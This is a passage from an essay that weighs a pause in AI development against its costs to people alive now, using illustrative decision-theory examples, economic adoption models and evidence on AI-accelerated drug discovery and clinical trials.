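| 0 to 0.1 points | 0 to 8.2 million | 18.6 million to 10.4 million lost | Continue |
| 0.5 to 5 points | 41 million to 410 million | 22.4 million to 391.4 million saved | Pause |
| 0 to 2 points | 0 to 164 million | From 18.6 million lost to 145.4 million saved | No verdict |

In the third case the government is clueless even about people alive now, so setting aside future generations doesn't help. The first result is also less secure, because the 30% is a guess. If the true share could be as low as 10%, the break-even point could be as low as 0.08 points. At that share, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough to justify the pause, so the government could no longer conclude that it should continue. The conclusion in favour of pausing is more secure. Even if AI would have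 prevented half of all deaths, the pause would break even at 0.38 points, still below 0.5.

A rule that requires every probability to agree can also seem too strict. If the evidence allowed a reduction of anything from 0.2 to 5 points, nearly the whole range would favour a pause, yet there would be no verdict. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the same contest, proposes a graded measure instead. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For the range from 0 to 2 points, the midpoint is 63.4 million lives saved and half the width is 82 million. Continuing serves as the baseline, with a value of zero and no width, so the score is

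63.4 ÷ 82 = 0.77

in favour of pausing. In this example, a score above 1 would mean that every probability in the range favoured the pause. The measure uses information that bracketing ignores, but it gives the ends of the range a great deal of influence, and Clifton thinks these are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice.

### Counting the old and the young separately

Treating everyone alive as one beneficiary hides a conflict. Old people are the most likely to die while they wait for new medicine, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of every age. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are 1.2 billion old people and 7 billion younger ones, and that 15 million of the 18.6 million deaths fall on the old. A pause breaks even for the old at

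15 million ÷ 1.2 billion = 1.25 percentage points,

and for the young at

3.6 million ÷ 7 billion = 0.05 percentage points.

For each range in the next table, the government would be clueless if it treated everyone alive as one beneficiary. The last column gives the result of the top-down rule after it separates the old from the young, assuming that the government would be clueless about any group that included future generations.

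| Possible reduction in risk | Better for the old | Better for the young | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 point | Continue | Unclear | Continue |
| 0.1 to 2 points | Unclear | Pause | Pause |
| 0.1 to 1 point | Continue | Pause | No verdict |
| 0 to 2 points | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict |

The first row is hard to accept. The government continues for the sake of 1.2 billion people and sets aside the other 7 billion, because it cannot tell whether a pause would help them. But a pause might save up to 70 million of those younger people and would cause at most 3.6 million deaths among them. In the second row, the government sets aside the old in the same way. A small change in the evidence, or in how officials divide up the population, can therefore reverse the policy. Hedden's objection is strongest here, because the effects on the larger group are unresolved but clearly important.

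Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours neartermism, because people are generally more clueless about distant effects than about immediate ones. But a government that brackets the far future must still count the people alive now whom AI might kill. Di Giovanni doubts that anyone knows of an action that lowers the risk from AI in expectation. If he is right about pauses in AI development, their effect on people alive now is also unclear, and bracketing gives no general reason to reject them.

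Bracketing therefore supports Barnett's attention to the near term, at least if he can defend a suitable choice of beneficiaries, but it does not by itself support acceleration. When everyone alive is counted together, the illustrative figures imply that bracketing favours continuing at the present pace only if the evidence rules out that a year's pause would reduce extinction risk by more than 0.23 percentage points. Similarly, if bringing AI forward by a year would save the same 18.6 million lives, bracketing favours doing so only if the evidence rules out that the extra speed would increase extinction risk by more than 0.23 percentage points.

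## Precaution, robustness and keeping options open

Bracketing does not settle whether a pause in AI development is right when the evidence allows it to be either good or bad for people alive now, but a government still has to choose. Several older rules give an answer in such cases without using probabilities, though one example shows how far they disagree.

Suppose AI is either safe by default, safe only if researchers get an extra year to work on it, or unsafe whatever anyone does. The government can let development continue, pause it for a year, or ban it permanently. The invented scores below run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome.

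| | Safe by default | Safe only after a year's extra work | Unsafe regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| **One-year pause** | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| **Ban** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If AI is safe anyway, the pause does little harm because it delays the benefits by only a year. If AI is unsafe regardless, development resumes after the year and ends in the same catastrophe. The ban gives up most of the benefits but guarantees a score of 40.

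### Preparing for the worst

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Continuing and pausing could both score 0, whereas the ban never scores below 40, so a government that follows maximin would ban AI.

The main objection is that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. If the ban scored 1 in every future, the government would still have to prefer it to a pause that scores 95 and 80 in two futures out of three. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers the models economists use for climate policy, describes the rule's results as often too conservative. Maximin also gives no guidance if every option could end in catastrophe. For example, if a secret programme could defeat the ban, all three options would have a worst score of 0.

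The strongest precautionary principles have a similar problem. A rule against doing anything that might cause a catastrophe would forbid building advanced AI, but it would also forbid a ban on advanced AI, since a world without the technology might be less able to stop an engineered pandemic. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower principle that uses maximin only under conditions taken from John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, to avoid basing policy on far-fetched scenarios.

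A decision about superintelligence arguably meets the conditions in Gardiner's principle about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It is much less clear that people care little about the gains, which may include a cure for someone's cancer. The principle therefore supports a ban only if life without advanced AI is already nearly good enough. It also requires that threats be realistic, which is hard to judge without at least a rough probability. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will disagree about whether this requirement is met.

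### Regret and good-enough results

Under minimax regret, an option's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score available there. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to policies drawn from 100 model structures, because economists disagree about how likely each structure is to be right.

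| | Worst score | Regret in the three futures | Largest regret | Futures scoring at least 40 | Futures scoring at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 0 | 0, 70, 40 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| **One-year pause** | 0 | 5, 0, 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ban** | 40 | 60, 40, 0 | 60 | 3 | 0 |

Minimax regret favours the pause, but its choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy that scores 10, 10 and 90. The best score in the third future is now 90, so the pause has a regret of 90 there. The ban's largest regret is still 60, and the new policy's is 90. Minimax regret now favours the ban over the pause, although the government has learned nothing about either and does not intend to adopt the new policy.

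Robust satisficing means choosing the option that does well enough in the widest range of futures. It is associated with Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who developed a method of planning under deep uncertainty called robust decision-making. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision-support methods, describes a similar procedure. Analysts draw up candidate policies and a large set of possible futures, look for the uncertain factors that most affect each policy's performance, and then measure robustness by regret or by how often a policy performs acceptably.

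In the example, if 40 is good enough, the ban succeeds in all three futures. If the threshold is 75, the pause succeeds in two futures, continuing succeeds in one, and the ban succeeds in none. The result is very sensitive to the threshold, since raising it from 40 to 41 changes the choice from the ban to the pause. If the threshold is 96, the government should continue.

In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask why a decision-maker should follow the rule and settle for a good-enough option, when they could take robustness into account and still look for the best one. They also ask whether the rule is plausible only because people tacitly treat the futures as having probabilities. For example, if the ban scored 80 in the third future and the threshold were 75, the pause would succeed in two futures and the ban in one. If an analyst then split the third future into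 three versions, according to how the AI escapes control, the ban would succeed in three futures out of five and the pause in two. Counting futures equally works much like giving them equal probabilities, and the result depends just as much on how they are divided.

An orthodox Bayesian would assign explicit probabilities to the futures. If the three original futures are equally likely, the expected scores are about 37 for continuing, 58 for the pause and 40 for the ban. If the first two futures remain equally likely, the ban has a higher expected score than the pause only when the probability that AI is unsafe regardless exceeds 54%. The pause is better than continuing as long as the second future is at least one fourteenth as likely as the first. A government that cannot give exact probabilities may still be confident that they are above or below these thresholds.

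### What it is worth to wait and learn

So far the government has had to choose once and for all. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a developer who does not yet know how valuable a natural area is. Building now cannot be undone if the area turns out to be valuable, but a developer who waits can still build if it turns out to be ordinary. Waiting therefore has an extra value, now called option value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. This value is greater when a mistake would be harder to undo and when more information is on the way.

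Suppose that a year's pause would reveal which of the three futures is real, and that the government would switch to a ban if it learned that AI is unsafe regardless. The pause then scores 95, 80 and 40 in the three futures. With equal probabilities, its expected score rises from 58.3 to 71.7, so the ability to change course is worth about 13 points. It would be worth about 7 points if the year's research had only a 50% chance of detecting the danger, and nothing if nobody learned anything.

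A pause of this kind does at least as well as the ban in every future, so none of the rules ranks the ban above it. If a pause really does keep options open, much of the difference between the rules' rankings disappears. But waiting also has irreversible effects, because people who die during the pause cannot benefit from what the government learns. The example accounts for this only by deducting five points from the pause if AI is safe by default.

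### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. A sector should switch when

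gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the probability that the sector would then be stuck with the technology. In the illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the expected loss is at first 0.5% a year of what a stuck sector would lose. If no disaster happens, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

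In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. This is because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total. Both reasons depend on the damage being larger than what the technology produces. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume smaller damage, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

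These figures do not support a 40-year moratorium on AI. The model describes how widely people use a technology, and some sectors adopt it well before the 40 years are over. Its single representative household never ages or dies, so a delay reduces output but causes no deaths. If AI could cure ageing, leaving out those deaths would be an enormous omission. The disaster in the model is also survivable, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

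Their case for regulation is more general. Firms do not pay for all the harm they cause, so without regulation they adopt the technology too fast. If officials cannot tax each sector according to its risks, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In the first period of his two-period model, society chooses how widely to use AI, and wider use makes any hidden harm more likely to be discovered. In the second, society can respond to what it has learned.

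Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that results in the second period count for 0.9 as much as those in the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and society can then withdraw AI, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of

(1 + 0.9) × 1 ÷ (4 + 0.9 × 1) = 39%.

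(The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but it should be a plus, given the expected value from which Gans derives the formula.) Society accepts an expected loss at first to find out whether AI is safe.

If society cannot undo adoption, the best starting level of AI use can be lower or higher than it would otherwise be. At a 20% probability of harm, someone who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should start with about 69% of full use. At 26%, someone who would otherwise have rejected it should start with about 47%, because this limited use might show that more is safe. Gans compares these cases with laboratory learning, in which tests reveal harms without public use.

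| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **From real-world use** | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, some pessimists speed up |
| **From laboratory tests** | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

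Learning by doing works for harms such as misinformation and cheating in schools, which people can observe and then reduce. Gans says that his paper is mainly about familiar harms like these. Learning by doing works badly for extinction, because nobody would survive to use the lesson. People might see warning signs in weaker systems before a fatal one exists, but a stronger system might behave differently. Barnett expects AI to become safer through use, as aeroplanes did. A commenter on his essay, titotal, accepts that society learns by using a technology but points out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Learning by doing may therefore be a reason to keep releasing AI systems, but not a reason to speed up their development.

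### A speed limit that moves

People can learn both by using AI and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways and may know more than its regulator. The firm also cares too little about harm to others, or gets too large a share of the gains. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

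The cap works because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it probably has private reasons to expect bad news, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst combination of a firm's motives and private knowledge. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the corresponding policy was a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on experiments.

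The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not deep uncertainty about AI, because the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous in order to set the cap. The model also has only one firm, so the technology cannot move to another country with a higher speed limit or none.

### How a pause can backfire

Option value counts in favour of a pause only if the government can end it at the right time and little happens elsewhere in the meantime. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong.

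One danger is that the pause never ends. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 led to a permanent phase-out. Bostrom compares the psychology of delay to that of a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always wants one more minute. Delay could also continue without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

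In the example with three futures, suppose that a pause without useful learning has a 30% chance of becoming a permanent ban. Its expected scores in the three futures are then 78.5, 68 and 12. If we ignore the third future, the pause is now better than continuing only if the second future is at least 37% as likely as the first, up from 7% without the risk of a permanent ban. In the third future, however, a pause that happened to become permanent would turn out better than one that ended.

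The work could move abroad or underground, or into military programmes if the law exempted national security. Military programmes would put more emphasis on weapons, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Moving the work in any of these ways could weaken the case for a pause more than the pause becoming permanent would. If a careless developer gets ahead, the extra year of safety work may never be applied to that developer's system. If the pause's score in the second future fell below 10, pausing would be worse than continuing in the first two futures and no better in the third.

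Enforcing a ban brings other dangers. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but if chips and algorithms keep improving, smaller and smaller computers will be able to train dangerous systems. A long ban might then require surveillance of offices and homes, and whoever controlled that surveillance could use it for other purposes.

A halt might be followed by a jump in AI progress because of a stock of unused computing power, often called an overhang. If the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, then after a ten-year halt a company could buy 16 times as much for the same money. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

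A badly timed pause could make later caution harder. If nothing goes wrong, people may conclude that the warnings were foolish and refuse to pause when it would help. Vague rules might also keep safety staff busy with paperwork that does not reduce the risk.

These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom most favours one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no inspectors and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he estimates that the lead would last a few months at most. A national moratorium can last longer, but is more likely to push work into the military or to become permanent. An international ban with strict inspections would leave fewer places for the work to go, which would also make the ban the hardest to escape if it turned out to be a mistake.

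### Replies from defenders of a pause

Defenders of a pause can answer that many of these scenarios describe a pause that fails, and that the remedy is to design a better one. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the worst kind of pause as typical. But any policy a government chooses might fail, so it should count the chance of failure against a pause, just as it should count the chance that safety measures fail against continued development.

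Supporters of a pause can point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without turning the world into a police state. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a great deal of power and specialised chips. This argument about enforcement is strong for a pause of a year or two, but it weakens with each year that dangerous systems get cheaper to train.

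Governments can avoid the overhang by extending the pause to the development of better chips and algorithms, or by lifting it gradually. A wider pause needs more intrusive enforcement, though, so reducing one danger increases the other. To keep the pause from becoming permanent, governments could agree in advance on the evidence that would end it. A fixed end date is easier to enforce, but evidence is a better guide because it allows a quick restart if tests go well and more time if they do not. However, it is hard to find a test that a safe system could pass and a dangerous one could not.

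Grace objects to the assumption that coordination requires something like a world government. Almost everyone avoids eating sand, and no treaty is needed because people understand that it would do them no good. Similarly, if developers came to believe that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, most would not want to build it. She also suspects that people who think about AI treat every force as either zero or overwhelming, so that a delay seems worthless unless it lasts forever. A rule that stops half of the dangerous projects may still be useful. However, her first point depends on developers agreeing about the danger, and they currently do not.

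Some writers would prepare for a pause without starting one. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI and recommends acting soon to preserve it, with relatively little sacrifice. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise want governments to become more capable while avoiding overregulation in the short term, and argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Such preparation keeps more options open than either an immediate ban or complete inaction. But it would give the state new powers that it might misuse, and the ability to stop AI is of little use if officials do not recognise when to use it.

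### Who has to prove their case

When the evidence is this weak, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Barnett favours a presumption of liberty, under which people should be free to innovate unless there is a strong case for stopping them. He can think of no historical event where general caution beforehand clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise slowly under extensive controls. He also denies that caution is a neutral starting point, because enforcing it takes coercion.

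Dickinson (2026) reaches a similar view from legal history in *Law Proofing the Future*. He finds that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the resulting laws protect established firms, suppress experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with brittle special rules.

This history is good evidence about technologies whose mistakes people survived and corrected. Britain could industrialise by trial and error because a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby, and others could then improve the boiler. History cannot contain a case in which too little caution killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it. The lack of such a case is therefore weak evidence that one cannot happen.

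A presumption of liberty also does not normally allow people to endanger others without their consent. It would protect someone who climbs a dangerous mountain, but not someone who tests explosives in a block of flats. Barnett could reply that almost every innovation imposes some risk on bystanders, and that he considers the risk of extinction from AI very low. That reply is reasonable given his estimate, but it makes the presumption depend on the size of the risk, which is what people dispute.

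Under a presumption of caution, companies must prove that an AI system is safe. If no test can prove this, a temporary moratorium becomes permanent by default. If critics must instead prove that the system is dangerous, they may not be able to do so until it causes a catastrophe.

A government could assign the burden of proof according to what it can undo. Developers of a much more capable system would have to make the case that it is safe, while anyone who wanted to restrict an existing medical tool would have to make the case that it is dangerous. Guy Raveh, commenting on Barnett's essay, suggests something close to this. He would speed up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down the large language models that cause most of the concern. Barnett answers that general-purpose AI agents would do far more for health than AlphaFold, and that the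 abilities that make them useful also make them risky. If he is right, a government can still be cautious about the dangerous systems and permissive about the rest, but patients will have to wait for many of the benefits they most want.

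## What a moratorium would do to people alive now

How much those patients lose by waiting depends on how quickly a more capable model leads to a treatment. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is an upper limit on the lives lost to a delay. The actual number is lower, because somebody still has to discover the treatment, test it on people, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it, and AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

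### From a better model to a life saved

A new drug takes 12 to 15 years to go from first research to approval, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Trials on people take up most of that time. Phase I tests whether the drug is safe, usually in a small group. Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I are approved.

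| Step | Usual time | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Research before the first trial** | Roughly 3 to 6 years | Under 30 months in one reported case |
| **Trials** | 8.3 years | Over 20% shorter, by one estimate |
| **Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)** | 9.9 months | Little left to gain |

The first figure is what remains of the 12 to 15 years. With both speed-ups in the last column, a drug would still take about ten years, followed by manufacture and delivery.

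Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the problem into a formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration + incompressible time.

They apply it to a three-year laboratory project with 24 months of thinking and writing, 9 months of practical work that machines could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for cells to grow or animals to develop. They estimate that current AI could double the speed of the first two parts, which would cut the project to 19.5 months. If future AI made the thinking and writing 100 times faster and the practical work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including the same 3 months of waiting.

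Those larger factors come from studies of particular tasks under good conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about them, and seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. All eight expected the time scientists need to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is small, but their doubts concern the steps where an estimation error matters most.

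The formula gives a smaller speedup for developing a whole drug than for a laboratory project. If the research takes five years and the trials take 8.3, making the research 100 times faster still leaves a total of more than eight years.

### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei makes the best-known optimistic forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can both analyse data and direct experiments. He guesses that they would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects this to include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, reducing cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

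Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If talent limits such discoveries, an AI that supplies a great deal of talent could make them ten times as frequent.

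Amodei thinks many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. When something works very well, the process is much quicker, as with the Covid-19 vaccines, which were approved in nine months. He therefore expects a highly effective drug to need only about a year.

The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because Covid-19 was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years from now would have to wait much longer for enough cases, however well the drug works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which also imagines a century of progress within a decade, predicts a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development.

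### Why a good drug can still have a slow trial

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo (2026) replies to Amodei by distinguishing the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. Better drugs raise the chance of success, but researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome they want to measure.

Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Scientists can test drugs for it on rats, whose bones respond much as human bones do, and 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. By Amodei's reasoning, osteoporosis drugs should be developed quickly. However, trials have to show that patients break fewer bones, and fractures are rare, so each trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two new osteoporosis drugs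 are now in late-stage development.

One solution is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome and reliably predicts it, such as bone density. AI could help find such measures, but getting bone density through the official process took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure more than any lack of scientific ability. Ageing is the hardest case, because showing directly that a drug makes people live longer would mean following large numbers of people for decades. This is a serious difficulty for the case for haste, which is strongest if AI cures ageing.

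In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine, safety checks add to these delays. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

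Charlie Guthmann, commenting sceptically on Barnett's essay, thinks approval takes at least seven years even if AI invents a drug instantly, so an AI that could do this in 2030 would not much affect the drugs people take until the early 2040s. The Covid-19 vaccines show that seven years is not a strict minimum. But he also points out that many people smoke even though they know they should not, and better medicine cannot save all of them.

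### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs, is the furthest along of those that generative AI designed from scratch. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to naming a drug candidate, according to the company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five to six years or more.

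In a trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 mg a day of a drug discovered by AI could breathe out 98 ml more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in Phase III, which should include 320 people. Each will take the drug for only a year, but the lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval, even if all goes well. AI saved several years in the laboratory, but the remaining testing and approval look much like those of any other drug.

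Another drug, zasocitinib for the skin disease psoriasis, has already completed Phase III. Takeda, which owns it, reports that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and the FDA should decide on it early in 2027. Aigazine's *Takeda's AI-Discovered Psoriasis Drug Hits 50% PASI 90 in Phase 3 Trials* reports that Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with AI techniques, though it is unclear how much the AI contributed. Approval would make many people more comfortable but save few lives, because psoriasis seldom kills.

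More than 173 drug programmes that began with AI were in clinical development in early 2026, according to MedCity News (2026). Results exist for far fewer. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 such drugs passed Phase I and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. In the past, 40% to 65% of drugs passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates but has not yet become better at picking the right biological target.

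If the gain in Phase I is real and nothing else changes, raising the pass rate from about 52% to 87% would increase the share of drugs that eventually win approval from 7.9% to about 13%. That would be valuable, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

Even this estimate is shaky. With only ten drugs, four Phase II successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies supplied much of the data and use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. Many of the drugs also act on targets that biologists already understood well, which may explain their safety. Even so, in a survey of people in the industry that Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* describes, 15% thought AI was already transforming drug research, and three quarters expected it to transform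 drug discovery by 2030.

### How many deaths, and by when

Neither side gives the share of deaths that AI would prevent in a particular year, but the arguments can produce rough figures. Chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes cause 74% of the world's deaths, according to OpenAI. The share of all deaths that new treatments for them would prevent is

0.74 × share of those deaths the treatments can prevent × share of patients they reach.

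Suppose, optimistically, that in the tenth year after a very powerful AI arrives, the treatments can prevent 80% of these deaths and reach half of the people who need them. Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The treatments would then prevent 30% of all deaths, or about 18 million a year at current rates. In a sceptical case, the few drugs through trials by then can prevent 10% of these deaths and reach a quarter of patients. They would prevent 2% of all deaths, or a little over a million a year.

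The 80%, 10% and 25% figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about AI's abilities can differ by a factor of fifteen on how much harm a delay would do. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about clinical trials and hospitals, which are easier to study than superintelligence.

The effect of a halt also depends on what limits the supply of new drugs. If every drug takes ten years to reach patients, a one-year halt makes each new drug arrive a year later. But if trials have room for 100 drugs a year and 300 are already waiting, a year without new candidates need not reduce the number of trials. The halt would still do harm if the missing candidates were much better than the waiting ones. A government could also expand trials during a halt, which would do some good whether or not AI development later resumed.

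### Halting new models and halting the use of old ones

A halt to new frontier models would leave existing models in use, including those behind all of AI's achievements in medicine so far. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If so, a halt would do little harm at first, because hospitals and laboratories still need years to learn to use the current models.

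*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives an idea of how large this unused benefit might be. It reports a study in which an AI system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results may not hold for real patients, who forget symptoms and miss appointments, and the sepsis tool is a reason for caution about results from outside the hospital. Still, a halt to new models would not stop anyone from testing this system on real patients.

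A halt to the use of existing models would be far more harmful. Doctors would lose many of the at least 1,200 FDA-approved AI applications, most of which help read scans, according to City Journal. OpenAI would have to cut off the roughly 200,000 people a week who use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 do not ask for this, but the Sanders and Casar bill might cover some existing models because it would ban any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

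Halting only new models does more harm the longer the halt lasts. In the three-year project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, current AI already saves 16.5 months, and future AI might save another 16. During a one-year halt, laboratories could still be working towards the saving from current AI. After ten years, they would probably have achieved it and would be missing the additional saving from future AI.

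### Whether narrow medical AI would be enough

A government could also exempt AI built for a single medical purpose. Biologists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures than comparable colleagues, according to a study that OpenAI cites. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in several areas of molecular biology, smaller or more targeted models matched or beat larger general ones.

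Barnett doubts that such tools can do enough, because a cure requires much more than a discovery. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in every hospital, since the scanners depended on other industries, such as large liquid helium plants. So he predicts that better medical AI alone will not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease. General-purpose agents could do many kinds of the work a cure requires, from planning a factory to running a trial. Amodei agrees. He wants AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a biologist does, and says people who think of it as a tool for analysing data have misunderstood him.

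The MRI example is a good reason to think narrow AI won't be enough for the most ambitious cures, but also to expect those cures to arrive slowly, since people would still have to build the helium plants after an AI designed them. Barnett's comparison also leaves out the option of combining narrow tools with today's general models. Researchers would still have both under a halt to new models, and today's general models can already carry out long tasks on their own. The benefit forgone in a halt is whatever the next models could add to this combination.

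### Jobs and incomes

The economic gains from AI are still small enough that economists disagree about whether they can detect them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate for August 2024 that put the rise in US labour productivity from AI at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. People use AI far more now, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) still called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. A halt to new models could quickly end part of this boom, so its first economic effect might be a fall in investment, long before people felt the lack of better models.

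A moratorium might also protect jobs. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers cut back on hiring rather than dismissed people. The report names AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates may also have discouraged hiring, and the pre-pandemic trend is an uncertain guide to how many jobs would exist without AI.

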